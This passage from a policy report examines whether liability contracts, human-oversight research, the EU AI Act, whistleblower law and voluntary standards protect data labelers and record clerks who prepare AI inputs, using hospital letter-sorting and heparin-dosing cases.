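Complaints have risen sharply. Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator in this area, received about 5.8 million complaints about credit and consumer reporting in 2025. The total is a poor measure of how often furnishers supply wrong data, because a complaint isn't a proven error and the credit bureaus say many complaints come from firms that charge people to challenge accurate debts.

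ProPublica found that Experian, one of the three big credit bureaus, resolved nearly 20% of complaints in consumers' favour in 2024 but less than 1% in 2025, after the Trump administration took over the CFPB and enforcement weakened. Equifax, which had agreed to a CFPB order on its handling of disputes days before the change of government, showed no similar decline. beSpacific's *Credit Bureaus Are Leaving More Mistakes on Frustrated Consumers’ Reports* quotes Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center, who says that only "a lawsuit or a regulator" makes the bureaus try.

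Wu's organisation is suing the administration over the CFPB, so she isn't neutral, and a comparison of two companies can't prove much. The figures also cover bureaus rather than furnishers. Still, they fit the explanation that companies correct records when someone is likely to force them to. This suggests that furnishers may neglect the four duties that only officials can enforce if officials are unlikely to act.

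A law like this could work for many records that AI systems read. A patient could see her recorded weight, dispute it and insist that the hospital tell everyone who had received the wrong figure. Such a law would work badly for training data. The 300 mislabeled letters were about other people, so the woman with bowel cancer had no reason to ask anyone to correct them.

### What labeling contracts pass on

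Contracts determine who bears the cost after the victim has been paid, and they can leave it with the companies in the middle of the chain, which A&O Shearman calls the "squeezed middle". For example, a hospital may insist that the developer accept liability, while the maker of the underlying model refuses to accept any. Honigman's *AI insurance gap* reports that contracts with AI vendors heavily favour the vendors. Insurers are increasingly limiting or excluding cover for AI losses, so a small vendor's promise to cover a customer's losses may be worth very little.

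Labeling firms and their clients mostly keep their contracts private, so it isn't known how often the firms agree to pay for harm from bad labels. Even when a firm does agree, its payment may cover only part of the loss. Suppose the developer paid 20 pence a letter, or £8,000 for all 40,000, and the contract capped the firm's liability at its fee. If the developer had to pay the woman £100,000, it could recover at most £8,000 from the firm and would have to pay the other £92,000 itself.

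The firm could in principle write a similar clause into its labelers' terms. Split among sixty people, £8,000 is about £133 each. If they earned 5 pence a letter, each made about £33 for the job, so the firm would be demanding four times their pay. Suing them would cost more than it brought in, particularly if they lived in several countries. There seems to be no public example of a firm making individual labelers compensate anyone for what an AI system did with their labels.

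Labelers also bear the risk when clients reject their work without paying. A client can do this without a court, an expert or proof that the labels harmed anyone.

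## Whether oversight rules cover the people upstream

Oversight duties are meant to prevent harm, whereas liability rules determine who pays after it happens. Most AI oversight rules assign the job of oversight to a person near the end of the pipeline, who watches the system's output and can step in.

### What an overseer can see

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. One of their examples is a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses that colleagues make with an AI tool for finding bleeding in brain scans. According to *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), overseers should notice malfunctions, flag inaccurate outputs and recognise outputs that may violate someone's rights. *Human oversight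 of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that researchers regard reviewing outputs as key to overseeing any AI system.

But a bad input can produce an output that looks reasonable. In the heparin case, the clerk typed a weight of 154 kilograms instead of 70, and the dosing system set the pump to 2,772 units an hour. Typing 1,540 would have produced a rate of 27,720, which any nurse would have noticed, and typing 75 would have produced 1,350 instead of 1,260, which would hardly have mattered. The dangerous errors are large enough to cause harm but small enough to look plausible. Some patients do weigh 154 kilograms, so a nurse has little reason to object to the rate on the pump unless she also looks at the patient.

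Errors from training data can be hard to spot because they are rare. Suppose one in 200 letters in a hospital's routine pile should have been urgent. An overseer who reads 20 letters from the pile has about a 10% chance of finding at least one. For a 95% chance she would have to read about 600, and she would also have to know that "2WW" marks an urgent two-week-wait referral.

Gaube and colleagues accept that catching errors depends on whether they are detectable, whether the overseer can detect them, and whether she can do anything useful about them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) counts changing a system's inputs as one way to intervene, but the nurse will correct the weight only if she suspects it's wrong.

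Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of oversight. Besides the person who checks individual outputs, a developer might study months of results and retrain the system, and a compliance officer might make sure the developer does so. Someone studying months of results would probably have noticed cancer patients in the routine pile, but only after some had waited too long.

### How well overseers perform

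Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 policies that relied on people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He thought the policies also make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms, because everyone assumes the overseer will catch the mistakes. He wanted agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it was suitable and that people could oversee it.

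Some of the evidence came from Green's earlier work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which he and Yiling Chen gave people the case files of defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. In some conditions the score widened the racial disparity in people's decisions. The same work mentions a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer.

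Newer experiments have mostly supported Green's conclusions. In a study for the European Commission (2025), 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were just as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one programmed to be fair. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions but didn't eliminate it, partly because the professionals had biases of their own.

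Researchers at the University of Washington found something similar when people chose three of five job applicants to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and names and club memberships hinted at their race. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that when the researchers supplied biased recommendations, people's choices reflected the bias.

In both experiments the overseer was looking for a pattern that no single case reveals. If two applicants are equally good, choosing either is reasonable, and the unfairness appears only over many choices. An overseer of a system with badly labeled training data has much the same problem. The experiments are weaker evidence about wrong records, because the participants weren't checking facts they could look up.

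People do better when they can see the correct record. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines a real child-welfare hotline where staff used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. Because of a technical glitch, the software sometimes showed the wrong score. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, it was miscalculating inputs about families' previous contact with child welfare services. The staff made better decisions because they could look up the correct history themselves and knew how to interpret it.

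Many of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong, so the case doesn't show how staff would have coped with very wrong ones. It does count against the idea that people always defer to a machine. A second source of information helped the staff, and the nurse at the pump also has one if somebody gives her time to use it. A second source helps much less with training data, because no overseer in a hospital can reread 40,000 old letters.

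All this evidence is limited because, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* points out, most studies either use artificial checking tasks or are purely theoretical, and researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in their ordinary work. Experienced staff may do better than volunteers in an experiment, but they may also do worse, since *Secure human oversight of AI* warns that poor working conditions reduce attention and motivation.

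Gaube and colleagues worry most about badly designed oversight that creates an illusion of control, where a person is responsible for preventing harm but has no real ability to do so. If overseers often can't see a bad input, rules that depend on them need another way to catch it, and the people who prepared the input could help.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls a medical device. The duties discussed here for such systems do not apply yet, because a July 2026 amendment, reproduced in the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical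 devices.

A system already on the market by then will be exempt from the duties unless its design later changes significantly. But developers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

The duties about training data are in the European Commission's text of *Article 10*. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, has to manage how people collect, label, clean and update the data. It must write down its assumptions about what the data measure, look for gaps, and take account of the setting in which customers will use the system. The data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible". (The Commission's own summary leaves out those words and makes the rule sound much stricter.)

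Article 10 could help patients if the letter-sorting software counted as high-risk, because its developer would then have to consider whether labels from people who had never worked in a hospital were suitable for use in one. But the duty falls on the developer as an organization. The article lists labeling as an operation but doesn't mention labelers, and it gives them no information, authority or protection.

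*Article 17*, in the Commission's edition, comes closer to assigning the work to someone. It requires the developer to have a written quality system that covers data labeling and sets out the responsibilities of "management and other staff" for it. This could lead the developer to name a head of labeling who answers for the guide. But freelancers on a platform are probably not "staff", and the developer can assign responsibilities to people without giving them any power.

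*Annex IV* also requires the developer to provide datasheets that describe where the data came from and how people labeled them. The people responsible for testing must sign and date their reports. Nobody has to sign the labels or the labeling guide, even though a test that uses the same labels will repeat any mistakes in them.

*Article 14*, on human oversight, requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, resist relying on it too much, override it and stop it. They have this role only "during the period in which [the systems] are in use". A labeler finishes her work before that period begins, and a clerk who works during it gets none of these powers unless the hospital also makes her an overseer.

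For systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 normally requires two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. This guards well against a mistake by one checker. But if a police clerk has filed Mr Novak's photograph under Mr Horvat's name, both checkers will agree that Mr Novak's face on the camera matches the photograph, and send officers to arrest Mr Horvat.

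Of these articles, only *Article 26*, on deployers, imposes a duty about run-time input. A deployer that controls the input data must make sure they are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. The article doesn't mention accuracy, so the clerk's 154 might not breach the rule. A patient's weight is relevant to a heparin dose, and "representative" makes more sense for a set of data than for one number.

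EU data protection law partly fills this gap by requiring organisations to keep personal data accurate. That duty also falls on the hospital rather than the clerk. It wouldn't cover a record about a building, and the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, so neither law would have done much about an entry like the one for the school in Minab.

Article 26 also requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to support them. A hospital could make the clerk an overseer, or tell her to call the overseer whenever a weight looks odd, but neither is required. An employer must also inform workers before it subjects them to a high-risk system. That notice would help a clerk whose performance the software rates, but probably not one who only types in the numbers it uses.

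The remaining duty, in *Article 25*, is a written agreement between the developer of a high-risk system and any company that supplies components, tools, services or processes for it. The agreement must set out what information and help the supplier will provide. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes this as covering the developer's "input suppliers". The paper doesn't mention labeling firms, but labeling is a service, so a firm that labels data for one particular high-risk product seems to fit. The firm could object that its labels went into building the system and are not "used or integrated" in it.

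The 2026 amendment also allows fines for breaking this rule. The agreement exists to help the developer comply with the Act, so information passes downstream to the developer. It does not require the developer to tell the labeling firm what the labels are for, or the firm to tell its workers. The EU's AI Office may draft voluntary model terms for these contracts, and could easily include a clause giving labelers a way to ask questions and get answers.

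The Act's duty to support "AI literacy" doesn't cover labelers either, because it applies to staff and others who deal with the "operation and use" of a system. The clerk might qualify, but even then, the amended version lets her employer comply without ensuring that she reaches any particular level of knowledge.

### Protection for people who report a problem

Since 2 August 2026, EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act. Koivula and Koch explain in a guide for the Future of Life Institute that it protects contractors, subcontractors and suppliers as well as employees. An employer can't dismiss someone, demote them or cut their pay for making a report. If it takes any such action after a report, it has to prove that the report wasn't the reason. An organisation with 50 or more employees must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give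 feedback within three months.

This is the strongest protection EU law gives people upstream, but it applies only when EU law governs the working relationship. It covers a labeler in Nairobi with an EU employment contract, but probably not one who accepted an American platform's terms.

The protection also applies to reports of lawbreaking, and most data problems are not obviously illegal. A labeler who writes "I don't know what 2WW means" is asking a question, so if her firm drops her for being slow or difficult, she may struggle to show that she reported a breach. Bad labels in a high-risk system won't breach Article 10 until December 2027 at the earliest, because the article won't apply before then. She might have a case under older laws on product safety or data protection.

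The Commission also has a confidential online tool that lets people at AI developers report suspected breaches, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. This could suit an engineer who finds that her employer faked its test results, but it is too formal for someone who only wants to know what an abbreviation means.

### Voluntary standards

The American counterpart to the Act's list of duties is the AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published it in January 2023. An organisation that follows it sets up policies and roles, works out what could go wrong with a system, measures the risks and deals with them.

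The framework does include people upstream. An appendix lists "data providers" among those who help design a system, alongside data engineers and subject experts. NIST recommends making roles and lines of communication clear to everyone in the organisation, and collecting feedback from people outside the team that built the system. A developer could follow these recommendations by setting up a direct line between labelers and hospital staff. But it could also follow them by circulating a chart of its own departments, because NIST doesn't say that labelers should learn a system's purpose or be protected from retaliation if they complain about it.

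International standards go somewhat further. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes a management system for AI, and an organisation can pay an outside auditor to certify that it has one. The standard's controls include assigning roles, recording where data came from, dividing responsibilities with suppliers, and having a process for reporting concerns. The accompanying guidance recommends opening that process to contract workers as well as employees, allowing anonymous reports, and protecting those who make them from reprisals.

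That would be a real gain for labelers, but only if the company they contract with adopts it. That company is typically a labeling firm or platform rather than the developer, so the developer's certificate might not help them. The guidance is also not binding, and an organisation can leave out controls if it justifies the decision.

The related ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning and includes advice on organizing labeling work, which should help managers produce better labels. Like Article 10, it mainly treats labeling as a process to manage rather than one in which labelers have a say.

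### Documents about data, and guidance on data workers

A datasheet is a document that accompanies a dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed it in *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018. In it, the dataset's creators explain why they made the dataset, who collected the data and for what pay, how they labeled the data, and who will correct errors. If the hospital had read in a datasheet that sixty contractors labeled the data, none with hospital experience, it might have tested the software more carefully.

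Mark Díaz and colleagues extended the idea to labelers in *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022). Their questions cover how a client chose its labelers, what it paid them, how the platform let the two sides communicate, and what happened when labelers disagreed. A client that answers these questions may at least notice if it never communicated with its labelers.

Both documents primarily inform people who use the data. The client usually fills them in, although Rothschild and colleagues point out that the workers who collected or labeled the data are best placed to provide the details. A datasheet could state a project's purpose in its first line without any labeler seeing it. Qian and colleagues say that few organisations have adopted such documents, partly because nobody holds them to account if they don't. Annex IV will require such documentation for high-risk systems, but only a general description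 that need not say who the labelers were or whether they could ask questions.

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, universities and campaign groups, focuses on the workers instead. Its 2022 guidelines recommend paying labelers more than the local living wage, testing a task before launching it, checking the instructions, and communicating regularly with workers. Its *Responsible AI Starts with the Data Supply Chain* announced two further documents for companies. One helps companies question their labeling vendors about the treatment of workers, and the other lists what companies should monitor and publish about their use of data workers.

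An earlier article, Partnership on AI's *AI and Human Rights*, explains that good intentions often fail because several teams within a company, as well as several other companies, make decisions that affect labelers. One team might promise prompt answers to labelers' questions while another signs a contract that forbids contact with them. Partnership on AI recommends borrowing methods from industries such as clothing and minerals, where companies investigate working conditions among their suppliers. It also thinks workers should help design the rules.

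This approach is the most useful of these to labelers, but it is entirely voluntary. It offers record-keepers much less, because a hospital clerk, for example, already has an employer, a salary and perhaps a union. She may mostly need someone to tell her that the field she fills in on her screen now controls a pump.

### Whether an input preparer can be in control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a less bureaucratic view of oversight. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), written with weapons and self-driving cars in mind, they argue that people can control a system without having a button to stop it, provided two conditions are met.

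The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter to those reasons. A weapon meant to spare civilians meets it only if the presence of civilians changes what the weapon does. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

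The idea of tracing comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it leaves the road, but we still hold him responsible because we can trace the crash back to when he was sober and ordered another drink, knowing he would be driving home. Similarly, a system's behaviour may trace back to a choice that somebody made years before, knowing what might follow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets a stricter condition, requiring that the person was also able to influence the behaviour.

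Because the design history counts, nothing prevents an input preparer from being the person in question. Several people in the report's cases come close:

| Person | Understood the possible effects? | Understood that others could hold her or him responsible? | Could influence the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the sixty labelers | No | Probably not | Hardly |
| Manager who wrote the labeling guide | Partly, if she knew it was for hospital letters | Yes, or should have | Yes |
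| Clerk who typed 154 | No | Not for an overdose | Yes, for one patient |
| The same clerk after half an hour's training on the pump | For her own entries | Yes | Yes, for one patient |
| Analyst who noticed the change at Minab | Probably | Probably | Not enough, since the note never reached the target database |

After half an hour of training, the clerk understands what a wrong weight can do to a patient, so we can trace a careless entry to her. But she still doesn't understand the dosing software as a whole, so it would be a mistake to trace the system's general behaviour to her.

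The condition requires only one suitable person in the whole pipeline. If the developer's head of data understands the letter-sorting software thoroughly, the system may pass, even if all sixty labelers think they are sorting mail for a shop. The weaker version, which requires only understanding, would also be easy to abuse. A company could send its labelers a ten-page briefing about possible harms and then announce that sixty people understood the risks. Requiring influence as well prevents this, because the labelers couldn't have changed the guide.

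Tracking may be the better argument for involving people upstream. A system that reads records responds to the world only as far as somebody keeps those records up to date. If a school's entry still describes a barracks, the software will not respond to the presence of children, however well the people downstream understand the system.

### Five tests

To protect the public against bad inputs, an oversight scheme should identify the people who prepare them and tell those people what the inputs are for. It should also let them report a problem or stop work, protect them when they do, and keep a record of who changed what. The table shows whether each scheme meets these requirements.

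| Scheme | Names upstream roles? | Tells them the purpose? | Lets them flag or stop? | Protects them when they do? | Records who changed what? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | No, only operations | No | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 17 and Annex IV | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| AI Act, Article 25 | Companies only | No | No | No | No |
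| AI Act, Article 26 | No | No | No | No | Partly, in system logs |
| EU whistleblower law | Partly | No | Breaches of law only | Yes, if EU law governs the work | No |
| NIST framework | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 5259 | Partly | No | Partly | Partly, in guidance | Partly |
| Datasheets | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| CrowdWorkSheets | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly |
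| Partnership on AI's guidance | Yes | Not clearly | Partly | Mainly pay and conditions | No |

Some of these entries are matters of judgement. "Partly" in the last column, for example, usually means that an organisation must record how it labels data, where its data came from or what the system did, but those records may not show who changed a particular label or entry. A careful company could also do far more than a scheme requires.

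The column about purpose is the emptiest, though telling people the purpose would often take little effort. It is harder on secret projects, but the hospital's letter-sorting software wasn't secret. The sixty labelers could have learned from one sentence at the top of the guide that they were deciding how soon patients saw a doctor. Some might then have worried more about an abbreviation they didn't recognise.

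A defender of the AI Act could reply that the Act doesn't need to pass these tests, because a developer that must answer for the quality of its data has every reason to listen to labelers and knows better than a legislator how to do so. This argument has some merit, since requiring every developer to meet with labelers would produce many pointless meetings.

But the developer can only act on problems it hears about, and several things stop labelers from reporting them. Rothschild and colleagues note that a labeler usually has to report a problem online, often through another company, to a much more powerful client. A developer that never hears a complaint may believe that its guide is clear. Regulators could let the developer choose the method but require it to show that a labeler's question reaches someone who can answer it.

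### The burden on the weakest workers

If rules gave labelers a duty to report problems, companies could blame them for failing to report. After the delayed cancer referral, the labeling firm might point out that sixty people had a button marked "unsure" and none of them pressed it. The duty would then have created a new moral crumple zone at the other end of the pipeline, where people who earn a few pence a letter take the blame.

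Labelers also often aren't paid for the time they spend reporting. Suppose a labeler earns 5 pence a letter and spends a minute on each. If she spends ten minutes writing to a supervisor about "2WW", she loses 50 pence, or about 1.5% of what she makes from the whole job. That isn't much, but she gets nothing in return, and the client might decide she is slow.

This is a good objection to giving labelers duties, but a poor one to giving them rights. A labeler could have a right to ask questions, to skip a letter she doesn't understand and to be paid for the time, while the firm has a duty to answer. If she says nothing, she has waived a right without breaking any rule. Someone who knowingly labels letters at random could still be at fault, but for the random labeling rather than for failing to report.

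A hospital can reasonably require a trained, salaried records clerk to confirm whether a weight is in pounds or kilograms, if she has time to do it and someone to call. The duty should grow with a person's training, pay and authority, so the manager who writes a labeling guide should have a firm duty to find out what the abbreviations mean.

Answering labelers' questions also costs the firm money. If labelers flagged 5% of the 40,000 letters, somebody would have to answer 2,000 queries. At three minutes each, that would take 100 hours. Paying a booking clerk £20 an hour to do it would cost £2,000, a quarter of the £8,000 the developer paid for the labels. The bill should be much lower, because hundreds of the queries would concern the same few abbreviations, and each abbreviation would need only one answer. But a firm that competes on price won't offer to answer queries unless its clients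 pay for it or the law requires both the firm and its competitors to do so.

### When records become surveillance

A record of who changed what can also be used to monitor how people work. A firm that logged every click to find out who mislabeled a letter could use the same log to rank labelers by speed, dock their pay for pauses or drop the slowest tenth. Platforms' ratings already put similar pressure on workers, and Qian and colleagues report that people do extra work to protect their scores.

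Surveillance can also defeat the purpose of the other tests. Koivula and Koch advise potential whistleblowers to research their options on their own devices, because employers may be monitoring work devices. A labeler who thinks her firm studies everything she types is less likely to write that her instructions seem wrong.

Yet workers sometimes need the record more than anyone. A labeler who questioned "2WW" and got no answer can clear herself only if a record of her question survives. We know that an analyst noticed the change at Minab because a digital tool saved the note. When a firm deletes its records, everyone loses evidence, including the people with the least power.

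To explain the "2WW" errors, an investigator needs the labels, each version of the guide, the name of the person who approved it, and any questions that labelers raised. She doesn't need the labelers' names, because a code for each labeler would be enough to show that all sixty made the same mistake. The firm could keep the list matching codes to names where the managers who set pay can't see it.

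A hospital record is different, because someone may have to ask the clerk within the hour whether the weight she entered was in pounds. The entry should include her name and the name of whoever switched off the warning about unusual weights. Logs that track junior staff closely but omit their managers' decisions make it look as if only junior staff make mistakes.

Codes won't remove the conflict entirely, because the firm has to time everyone to catch a labeler who doesn't read her letters. It could have a computer flag impossible speeds, such as three or four seconds for a full page, and delete the other timings after a month. A flagged labeler should have a chance to explain before anyone matches her code to her name, since she may have read the letters offline and entered all her answers at the end.
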